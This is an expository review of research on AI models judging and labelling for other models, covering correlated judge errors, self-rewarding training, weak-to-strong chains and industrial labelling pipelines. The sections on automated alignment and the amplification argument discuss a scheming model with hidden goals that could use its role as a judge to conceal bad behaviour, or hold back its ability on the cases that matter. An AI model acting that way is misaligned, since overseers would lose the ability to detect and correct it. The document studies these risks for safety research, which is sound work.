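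Some of this association could arise without favouritism, because the measure also depends on how good the graded model is. For example, a judge might approve 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. About 95 per cent of its approvals would be correct for a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but only about 82 per cent for a model that answers half of them correctly.

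### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

Developers often use several judges in the hope that they will correct one another's mistakes. This works less well when the judges' errors are correlated. If n judges have errors of equal variance, and r is now the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then the variance of their average error is

variance = (one judge's variance / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

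The panel is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1/r, or 2 here.

Several studies have measured r on real panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used models from seven families, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with some of the strongest proprietary ones.

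| Panel | Number of judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the judges all agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

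The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although choosing the best judge after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Some items are ambiguous even for people, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. By the same formula, human annotators had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

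Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the three strongest judges were right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs from one benchmark, but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Models from different companies were about as strongly correlated as three versions of Google's Gemini. Goel and colleagues similarly found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

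Wrong answers in the benchmark could also produce this pattern. Suppose 5 per cent of its labels are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 3 per cent of pairs. The judges would appear to be 92 per cent accurate, their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, and they would seem to fail together about eight times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues showed that randomly reversing up to 10 per cent of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open judges. But those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels matter much less. To test this explanation for very accurate judges, somebody would have to recheck the pairs they all got wrong.

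A panel can have more effective votes and still be right less often. Hossain and colleagues combined six proprietary judges with five open ones and got 3.8 effective votes, compared with 1.4 for the three strongest judges, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time on this benchmark, compared with 93.3 per cent for the smaller panel's. The number of effective votes is more useful for deciding how much confidence to place in a result. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of outputs produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. In repeated samples from one category of the benchmark, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a test that counted each pair once.

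Better ways of weighting the votes don't solve the problem. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the other judges or with the model they were grading. This raised accuracy to 88.2 per cent, from 84.7 per cent with a simple majority, but weighting judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which judges were accurate, which requires trusted labels.

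### Shared errors in safety assessments

Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work of making more advanced AI systems safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that this could lead developers to trust a dangerous system even if none of the AI systems doing the work is trying to deceive them.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan that works much like a chain of judges. Each generation of AI systems helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe, and people or AI systems combine this evidence into an overall estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't measure this directly by giving the system a chance to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues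 think people make systematic mistakes in such judgements. An AI system that does research and is trained on human approval would then learn to produce work whose remaining errors are the ones reviewers overlook.

The assessment could be wrong even if every study were sound. Suppose a developer initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or scheming, then runs ten studies. Each study is twice as likely to give a reassuring result if the system is safe as if it is scheming, and all ten results are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety are 2¹⁰ to 1, a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, they count as only one study, and the probability is 67 per cent. Unlike the correlation between judges on a benchmark, this dependence may be impossible to measure, because there are no correct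 answers to compare the studies with.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but expect the problem to be worse with AI researchers. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data. They might make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, use arguments that people can't follow, or produce more work than anyone can review carefully. AI systems might also invent the measures that later research tries to improve, so a flaw in one would affect all of that research.

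Kohli's comparison supports the claim that models' errors are more correlated than people's, but only for short language tasks. How far this finding applies to research is unknown. Bowkis and colleagues point out that many of the errors current models make in research are still fairly easy to catch.

One objection is that later experiments often correct scientific mistakes. The reply is that a sufficiently powerful system might do irreversible harm before the mistake became apparent. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how well tests on weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones. If the tests predict it well, developers can find many shared errors before those errors become dangerous.

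Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make progress. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Researchers could test whether AI systems combine correlated evidence correctly on problems with known answers. They could also have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. However, a developer who relies on a few selected studies has to trust the system that selected them.

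### Repairing a judge with multicalibration

Developers can use human labels to correct some of the errors a judge has taken over from other models, without retraining the judge. Multicalibration requires a judge's confidence to match people's preferences within many groups of comparisons at once.

For example, suppose a judge is 55 per cent confident in the first answer in each of 2,000 comparisons. People prefer the first answer in 45 per cent of the 1,000 comparisons where it is longer, and in 65 per cent of the 1,000 where it is shorter. The judge looks calibrated overall because the two errors cancel, but it overrates long answers. Multicalibration changes its confidence to 45 per cent in the first group and 65 per cent in the second. The judge then chooses the shorter answer in both groups, which raises its accuracy in the first group from 45 to 55 per cent.

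*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to groups that nobody has defined in advance. Its method, CallM, takes a numerical representation of the difference between two answers and the judge's confidence in the first. It then uses human preferences to find groups in which the judge is too confident or not confident enough, and corrects the judge's confidence there. In tests on five datasets, with Meta's Muse Glimmer as the judge, the median error fell by about 64 per cent for groups defined by answer order, 60 per cent for those defined by answer length and 46 per cent for those defined by the model family that wrote the answers. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which groups to check reduced these errors further.

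The comparison with other methods is partly unfair because several of them don't use human labels. But CallM also had lower errors than methods that use human labels to make one overall correction, so adjusting for separate groups seems to help.

A developer with few expert labels would gain less. The experiments used four-fifths of each dataset for the correction, or about 59,000 human preferences for the largest. On the smallest dataset, which has 709 comparisons in total, the remaining error related to answer order was nearly five times as large as on the largest. The theoretical guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, such as dangerous answers, and don't cover errors that aren't reflected in the numerical representation.

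Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, instead train the judge to ignore irrelevant features. They create rejected answers with these features, such as a confident tone or invented citations, so that the judge learns not to reward them. They report that this reduces biases while largely preserving the judge's general ability. They also distinguish bias from errors caused by missing knowledge or poor reasoning. Teaching a judge to ignore a confident tone, for example, won't help it recognise a harmful combination of drugs.

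Multicalibration can only bring a judge's judgements closer to those of the people who supplied the labels. The largest dataset in the CallM experiments contains answers to safety-related prompts, but its labels mark which answer is more helpful. The corrected judge was better at predicting those labels, which doesn't make it better at recognising unsafe advice.

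## Experiments over several rounds of AI labelling

In a pure chain of judges, each judge passes only labels to the next. Most experiments with several rounds also reuse the model's outputs, so errors can spread through the texts the models learn from as well as through the labels. The experiments differ in whether they add outside information and in who measures the result.

### Weak models that label for stronger ones

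The best-known experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation began with a single step. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels alone. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. They measured

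performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

The baseline is the teacher's accuracy, whereas Ye and Benton measured gains relative to the untrained policy. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the larger model would reach 75 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 61.5 per cent has recovered 10 per cent of the gap.

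On 22 sets of yes/no language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is what a reward model does. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the teacher was nearly as large.

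In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, said this was some evidence that training on human feedback will not scale to models that know more than their raters. He added that the argument relies on an analogy between people and small models, which differ.

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70 per cent of yes/no questions and its student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the two must make the same mistake on at least 10 per cent. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 on the language questions,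 but finding that moment required correct labels. The rise and fall fits the theory that a student learns the broad pattern before the finer mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

One remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several changes to weak-to-strong training, and only a similar confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

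Burns and colleagues also tested chains in which each model labelled examples for the next larger one. Each chain had two intermediate models and three rounds of labelling, and only the first model trained on correct labels. In chess, the chains worked better than training the final model directly on the smallest model's labels, especially for the largest final models. In preliminary experiments, they helped only a little on the language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

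A chain helps most when short steps recover a larger share of the gap than long ones. Suppose four models of increasing size would reach 60, 65, 70 and 75 per cent accuracy with correct labels. If a direct jump from the smallest to the largest recovers 10 per cent of the gap, the largest reaches 61.5 per cent. If each short step recovers 40 per cent, the students in the chain reach 62, 65.2 and 69.1 per cent. Short steps did recover more in chess, but in reward modelling they recovered about as little as long ones. If every step recovers 10 per cent, the chain ends at 62.8 per cent, a gain of 1.3 points over the direct jump, which a preliminary experiment could easily miss.

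This reward-modelling test comes close to a pure chain of judges, because each model passed only labels to the next and human preferences were the standard. The chain did no better than a single jump, but a developer can't tell from that result whether agreement with people rose slightly or fell along the chain.

The setting may also have been too easy. The models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which probably made human-level knowledge easier to bring out than superhuman knowledge would be. Imitating people may also be easier for future models than imitating a smaller model was for these models.

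### Self-rewarding models

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models. In each round, one model writes several answers to every prompt and grades them, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it to prefer the answers it graded higher. The updated model writes and grades the answers in the next round, so each round builds on the outputs and labels of the last. With Llama 2 70B, the method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, by about 10 percentage points. A follow-up called meta-rewarding also had the model grade its own judgements, to make it a better judge.

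Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried the method on two versions of a smaller open model, Mistral-7B. They first taught each version to grade answers, using 2,000 examples. Then they ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each and no further labels from people or other models. A GPT-4 model measured the results by comparing the answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this judge's preference for long answers:

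| Round | Base version, win rate | Base version, length-controlled | Instruction-tuned version, win rate | Instruction-tuned version, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.4% | 10.7% | 16.1% | 23.5% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 12.6% | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 11.4% | 27.2% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 10.7% | 28.4% | 24.0% |

Both versions' length-corrected win rates peaked after the first round and had lost most or all of their gain by the third. The instruction-tuned version's uncorrected win rate kept rising, but its answers also became 85 per cent longer. Zhou and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent improvement came from length.

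The models were also poor judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Excluding ties, the base version's grades identified the better answer about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the instruction-tuned version's about 60 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, even if all the errors were random, learning a weak pattern would take about 25 times as many labels as with perfect ones.

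A model trained with DPO also contains a second judge. Training makes some answers more likely than they were under a fixed reference model, and the size of the change can serve as a score:

score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model),

where β is a constant, and a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt has been left out. If training works as intended, the answers that the model grades highly should also be the ones it has become more likely to write. On new pairs, however, the two judges disagreed 49.5 per cent of the time in the first round, 50.3 per cent in the second and 52.5 per cent in the third. Two judges that picked at random would disagree on half of the pairs. Whenever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must average at least about 25 per cent.

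They disagreed almost as often on pairs from the previous round, which the model had just trained on. Zhou and colleagues think the second judge still mostly reproduces the old labels for these pairs, so most of the disagreement comes from the updated model grading them differently from its predecessor. If so, successive generations of the judge agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. A changed verdict could be a correction or a new mistake.

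To make the labels more reliable, Zhou and colleagues trained the two judges to agree and used only the pairs on which they agreed. The base version's length-controlled win rate then rose from 10.8 to 14.5, 18.5 and 24.9 per cent over the three rounds. The instruction-tuned version's win rate rose from 22.1 to 28.8 and 34.8 per cent, then levelled off at 35.0. The base version reached only 15.9 per cent when an outside reward model supplied the labels.

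Agreement between the judges explains only part of this gain. Without the agreement training in the third round, the base version still rose from 18.5 to 22.7 per cent, and without the selection of pairs it rose to 22.4 per cent. The method also averaged verdicts from four judging prompts and penalised long answers in the later rounds.

Two judges inside one model can also agree because they share a bias, so RewardBench is a useful check, as its labels come from outside the loop. Pairs on which the two judges agreed had more accurate labels than either judge gave on its own. Over the rounds, the instruction-tuned version's accuracy on these pairs gradually fell with standard self-rewarding but rose with the new method.

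### The proof that self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain why self-rewarding improves models instead of making them collapse. Their proof covers a simplified version in which the model doesn't grade answers in writing. Instead,

reward = log(the model's own probability of the answer),

so the model's favourite answer always earns the highest reward. With perfect learning, each round raises the probabilities of all the answers to some power above one, then rescales them so that they add up to one.

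Suppose the power is 2 and the model starts by giving three possible answers probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. After one round the probabilities are 46, 36 and 18 per cent, and after three they are 73, 25 and 2 per cent. The calculation is the same whichever answer is right, so if the second answer is right, the model becomes confident in a mistake.

The theorem concerns only this growing confidence. It limits how often the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With n training examples per round and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this share of prompts is at most about

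1 / (γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely answer, over all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. κ₀ reflects the starting model's quality. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives its most likely answer. If that probability is always 40 per cent, κ₀ is 2.5. The proof assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the model can represent the ideal result of an update.

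Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so a poor starting model soon stops mattering. But their definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the term that stays, and extra rounds can at most halve the expression in brackets.

More confidence can still make a model more accurate. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two possible answers each, and gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on seven of them and 40 per cent on the other three. Its average accuracy is 54 per cent if it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, but 70 per cent if it always picks the more probable answer. Self-rewarding can bring out a model's knowledge in this way, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards based on a model's own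 probabilities beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. However, the improvement ends once the model always picks the more probable answer, and by then its accuracy on the other three questions has fallen from 40 per cent to zero.

Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds don't aim to match an outside preference, and the theorem contains no outside standard for the later rounds either. They consider the theorem consistent with experiments in which performance improves quickly and then levels off. Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned model followed this pattern with their new method, but both of their models declined after the first round under standard self-rewarding. The theorem doesn't directly apply to these models because they graded answers in response to a judging prompt.

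### Code models that review their own code

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained each of four open code models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, on its own programs for five rounds. In every round, the current model wrote programs, a review selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The main experiments added no outside data. The researchers then measured how often the model's programs passed the tests for standard programming problems.

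The researchers compared training without review to two kinds of review. The first used external checks with fixed rules. One rule accepted any program that compiled, and the other accepted any program that was neither very short nor very repetitive. The second was self-review, in which the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and the researchers kept the best-scoring quarter. One version scored programs by how predictable the model found them, and the other by how much more likely the model was to call them "good" than "bad".

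The table gives the share of HumanEval+ problems that each model solved with a single program, before training and after five rounds:

| Model | Start | No review | Best external check | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

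Every model ended well below its starting score, and review changed only how far it fell. On MBPP+, a second set of problems, StarCoder2 and Code Llama even did better without review than with either review listed for them here.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification. They prove that if a reviewer is equally likely to accept anything the model writes, the accepted programs have the same mix as the unreviewed ones. In the self-review that used "good" and "bad", scores rose while the programs got worse, which seemed to be a step towards this. But higher scores alone would not let more bad programs through, because the experiment always kept the best-scoring quarter. The filter stops working only when the ranking no longer separates good programs from bad ones. Self-review also did better than the external checks on HumanEval+ for three of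 the four models.

The external checks were weak substitutes for a human reviewer. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the last round, the compile check raised the share of accepted programs that ran successfully from 33 to 90 per cent, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. The main experiments did not filter programs by whether they solved the task, so they are poor evidence about training on verified solutions.

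In another test, Song and colleagues added verified programs from outside, equal to 5 per cent of the training data. After five rounds, the model kept 18 per cent of its starting score, compared with 25 per cent when they filtered the programs but added none from outside, and 36 per cent when they did neither. In theory, such a small share should not be expected to help much. If every round adds the same systematic error b, the total after five rounds is 5b, and it falls only to about 4.3b if 5 per cent of the data in each round is correct.

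That doesn't explain why the model did worse with the verified programs, though the difference may be due to chance. In another test, the researchers reversed about a fifth of the compile check's decisions at random, and the model kept 26 per cent of its starting HumanEval score, compared with 23 per cent without the reversals. The overall decline is clear, since every model lost more than a third of its HumanEval+ score under every review in the table, but the experiments are much less reliable for ranking the reviews.

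### The amplification argument

The essay *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* argues that training a model on its own outputs or feedback could magnify its existing faults. It draws on older research into classifiers that learn from their own labels. Simple versions of this method reinforced mistakes and hurt performance in image classification, although varying the images and training at a larger scale reduced the harm. The author accepts that experiments with language models had so far found more benefit than harm.

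Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, show how this can happen with social bias. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on short human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds, and each round's texts replaced those from the round before. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of human-written biographies, so every round included some human text.

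The researchers tested the model on human-written biographies it had not trained on, and measured bias as the difference between its success at recognising men's and women's professions. This measure rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test hardly changed. By the fifth round, the bias measure had reached 19.4 and the MMLU score had fallen from 42.1 to 32.1 per cent.

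Bias did not always keep growing. In another version, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The bias measure rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth. By then the MMLU score was 24.6 per cent, about the score expected from guessing.

Perplexity, a common measure of training progress, would have hidden all this. It is lower when a model predicts a text better, and it improved in every round of both versions. But Proskurina and colleagues computed it on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows only that the texts were becoming more predictable. A chain of judges could mislead a developer in a similar way if each judge is tested only on how well it predicts its predecessor's labels.

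There is therefore good evidence that some closed loops amplify ordinary errors. AI feedback helped most clearly when more information came from outside the loop. Bai and colleagues combined AI labels with human comparisons, and Burns and colleagues trained their first teacher on correct labels.

The essay also raises the more serious possibility that a model with hidden long-term goals could use its role as a judge to conceal bad behaviour or pass on its goals. None of these multi-round experiments tested this. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike argues that eliciting a model's full ability as a judge would help a great deal against deception. If misbehaviour is easier to detect than to commit unnoticed, a judge as capable as the policy should catch it. This argument is strong when the judge is honest, but weaker when the judge also has hidden goals, because it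 might hold back its full ability only on the cases that matter.

The essay's preferred solution is to leave the final verdict to people, possibly with help from AI critiques. Leike describes a test in which people looked for faulty programs with help from a model trained to point out bugs. They did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Conditions for improvement

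Wolf and colleagues' experiment is a useful comparison because a gold model labelled the current policy's outputs afresh in every round. The table sets it beside the experiments in which models learned mainly from their own or their predecessors' labels and outputs:

| Experiment | Reused | New outside information | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess chain | Labels | None | Correct moves | Better than a single jump |
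| Burns and colleagues, reward-model chain | Labels | None | Human preferences | No better than a single jump |
| Zhou and colleagues, standard self-rewarding | Outputs and labels | None | A GPT-4 model | Peak after the first of three rounds |
| Zhou and colleagues, agreement between judges | Outputs and labels | None | A GPT-4 model | Gains for two or three rounds |
| Song and colleagues | Outputs, with or without review | None, or 5% | Program tests | Decline by the fifth round |
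| Proskurina and colleagues | Outputs | Openings or examples from human texts | Human-written biographies and MMLU | Loss of knowledge, with bias rising at least temporarily |
| Wolf and colleagues | Outputs | Gold-model labels every round | The same gold model | Gains until the third round |

Models can sometimes improve over a few rounds without outside information. The larger chess models already had knowledge beyond their teachers' labels, and Zhou and colleagues' models seem to have contained knowledge that better-chosen labels could bring out. Once a model has used that knowledge, it needs a new source to keep improving, which may be why the instruction-tuned Mistral model levelled off in the third round.

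The outside information also has to correct the loop's errors. Human-written openings kept the biographies close to real ones in style, but gave the model no information about whether its associations between gender and profession were right. Fresh expert labels on the current outputs can correct such errors directly. A reliable answer key can too, because a wrong answer won't match it no matter how confident the model is. A compile check is much weaker evidence, since most kinds of programming error don't stop a program from compiling.

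None of the experiments in which a model trained on its own outputs tested whether keeping old data helps. Zhou, Song, Proskurina and their respective colleagues all trained on newly generated data in each round, which is riskier in theory. Some of the observed decline may therefore come from discarding good data rather than from AI feedback itself. Pooling the labels from all rounds did help in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

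These experiments also don't measure how often each new judge agrees with a human expert, which matters most for a chain of judges. RewardBench comes closest, but Zhou and colleagues' models changed as writers and judges at the same time. A direct test would keep the outputs fixed and train each judge only on its predecessor's labels, then repeat the chain with the old labels kept and with fresh expert labels added. Because the outputs stay the same, one set of 1,000 expert verdicts could test every judge in every version of the chain. If agreement were around 85 per cent, that set would be large enough to measure it to within about 2 percentage points.

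## Reports from large labelling pipelines

Companies that train language models combine a small number of human labels with many more from AI models. Their reports show how this works at full scale. But the company that built a pipeline usually also tests it, and it is often too expensive to repeat months of labelling to find out what each part contributed.

### From written principles to human-checked labels

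Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, is an early example. They had a language model compare responses for harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they picked one of their written principles at random and asked the model which response followed it better. They then used the probabilities the language model gave the two options as the label for training the reward model.

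People influenced these labels mainly through the principles. A label can be wrong because the principle is badly worded or because the model misapplied it. People have to judge some of the same pairs to find out how often the labels are wrong.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) made such checks a central part of their pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. To train reward models, they gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contain text generated by language models, and models also supplied many of the labels. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs gave no better results than training on the small starting set.

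### The first stage: eight rounds with people

The first stage produced about a million labelled pairs. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, which came from AI models, and kept the version that was most accurate on the gold labels, which people had verified. They also recorded the probability p that this version assigned to the option people chose in each gold pair.

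These probabilities determined which new pairs the pipeline fetched from the unchecked pool. For each gold pair, it fetched the k most similar ones, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

At p = 0.7, the formula gives 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the pipeline fetches 3 pairs. It fetches 4 at p = 0.51 and 1 at p = 0.95. A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong therefore brings in at least twice as many new pairs as one it gets right. This is a form of active selection, but the selected pairs go to AI annotators instead of people.

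The pipeline finds similar pairs by comparing their conversations and the notes that language models have written about each pair. The notes record the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and how to judge that pair. The comparison leaves out the two responses, so it is better at finding similar requests than similar judging mistakes, such as overrating long answers.

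Several language models then labelled the fetched pairs. Their prompts contained up to eight similar gold pairs with the human verdicts. Each model judged each pair several times, with the responses in random order. The pipeline combined the verdicts within each model, then across models. The new labels joined the silver set for the next round.

### The second stage: filtering without people

The remaining tens of millions of pairs already had labels from their original sources, and the second stage determined which of these to trust. The pipeline accepted a published label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, the AI annotators decided, again with similar gold pairs in their prompts.

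A second check used a "gold reward model", which the researchers trained only on human-verified labels. It kept a pair if the published label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model or the AI annotators. The two stages together left 26 million of the 40 million pairs. The researchers also tried reversing the preference labels of the rejected pairs.

Liu and colleagues used the gold labels to select the best reward model, decide which pairs to fetch, guide the AI annotators and train the gold reward model. Rising accuracy on these labels would therefore be weak evidence that a reward model had improved, and the researchers kept a separate set of human labels as a check.

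### The people behind the gold labels

Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did the human labelling. They spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Together they completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, which is less than half a per cent of the final 26 million. Liu and colleagues give only a loose upper limit of 500,000 human labels.

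The annotators could use search engines and language models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. They had to search the web for factual questions, and they had a language model run code. They also saw the AI-written notes on how to judge each pair. These rules probably prevented many careless mistakes, but they also mean the gold labels are not fully independent of AI models.

The labels did not come from specialists either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators lacked the expertise for some mathematics and coding problems, and consider language models more reliable on these. The annotators also prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. Accuracy on the gold set is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the difficult cases where a developer most needs an expert.

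### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline separately in the first round. Filtering new pairs with unguided AI labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human labelling raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the AI annotators similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points compared with unguided AI labelling, but that version also included human labels.

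The human labels helped much more when the annotators had good information. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Labels from annotators who had the AI-written notes raised it to 72.1, and labels from those who had the full rules and tools raised it to 74.2. Each set of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that.

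The researchers also ran all eight rounds without human labels, using only the best reward model and unguided AI annotators to filter the data. These are the average benchmark scores:

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI alone, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
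| Filtered by people and guided AI | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered by people and guided AI, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

This comparison comes close to testing a chain of judges with and without fresh human labels, because each round's reward model helps filter the data for later rounds. The version without people gained about 3 points, while the version with people gained 8. Unlike some of the closed loops in smaller experiments, the version without people didn't collapse. It probably avoided collapse partly because the responses came from outside the loop, so only the labels could get worse.

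The test may understate what people contributed, because the AI-only version used the main pipeline's pairs, which were chosen partly with human labels.

Reversing the rejected labels added 4.0 points by the last round when people were involved, but only 0.3 when they weren't. A reversed label is right only if the pipeline was right to reject the original, so the reversed pairs are useful training data if 90 per cent of rejections are correct but mostly noise if only 55 per cent are.

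### Agreement with people in the filtered data

In another test, different annotators relabelled the gold pairs. Unguided AI annotators matched the original verdicts on 75 per cent of objective pairs and 63 per cent of subjective ones. With human curation and similar gold pairs in their prompts, they matched 93 and 84 per cent. People without language-model tools matched 81 and 76 per cent. The original labels came from people who used such tools, so the test favours methods that also use them.

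For the second stage, people judged a random sample of the filter's decisions. They agreed with 86 per cent of its decisions to keep a label and 92 per cent of its decisions to reverse one. Most of this accuracy came from the gold reward model, which was trained only on human-verified labels and reached 84 and 88 per cent alone. Two older reward models used together reached 71 and 60 per cent.

If the 86 per cent figure holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels. Liu and colleagues conclude that the filter reduces systematic bias, but the overall rates can't establish this because they don't show whether the remaining errors are scattered or concentrated on one kind of request.

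### Budgeting the labels

Liu and colleagues suggest planning such a pipeline with a simple sum:

total cost = human cost × gold labels + AI cost × silver labels + filtering cost × filtered pairs.

One report puts the price of a human label at 10 to 70 cents. Its example uses 50 cents for a human (gold) label, 5 cents for a guided AI (silver) label and 1 cent for a filtering decision. It proposes spending half of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 gold labels and the rest on 500,000 silver labels and several million filtering decisions. But 500,000 silver labels would use up the other $25,000, leaving nothing for filtering. Buying 200,000 silver labels instead would leave $15,000, enough to filter 1.5 million pairs. If specialists' labels cost $50 each, $25,000 would buy only 500 gold labels.

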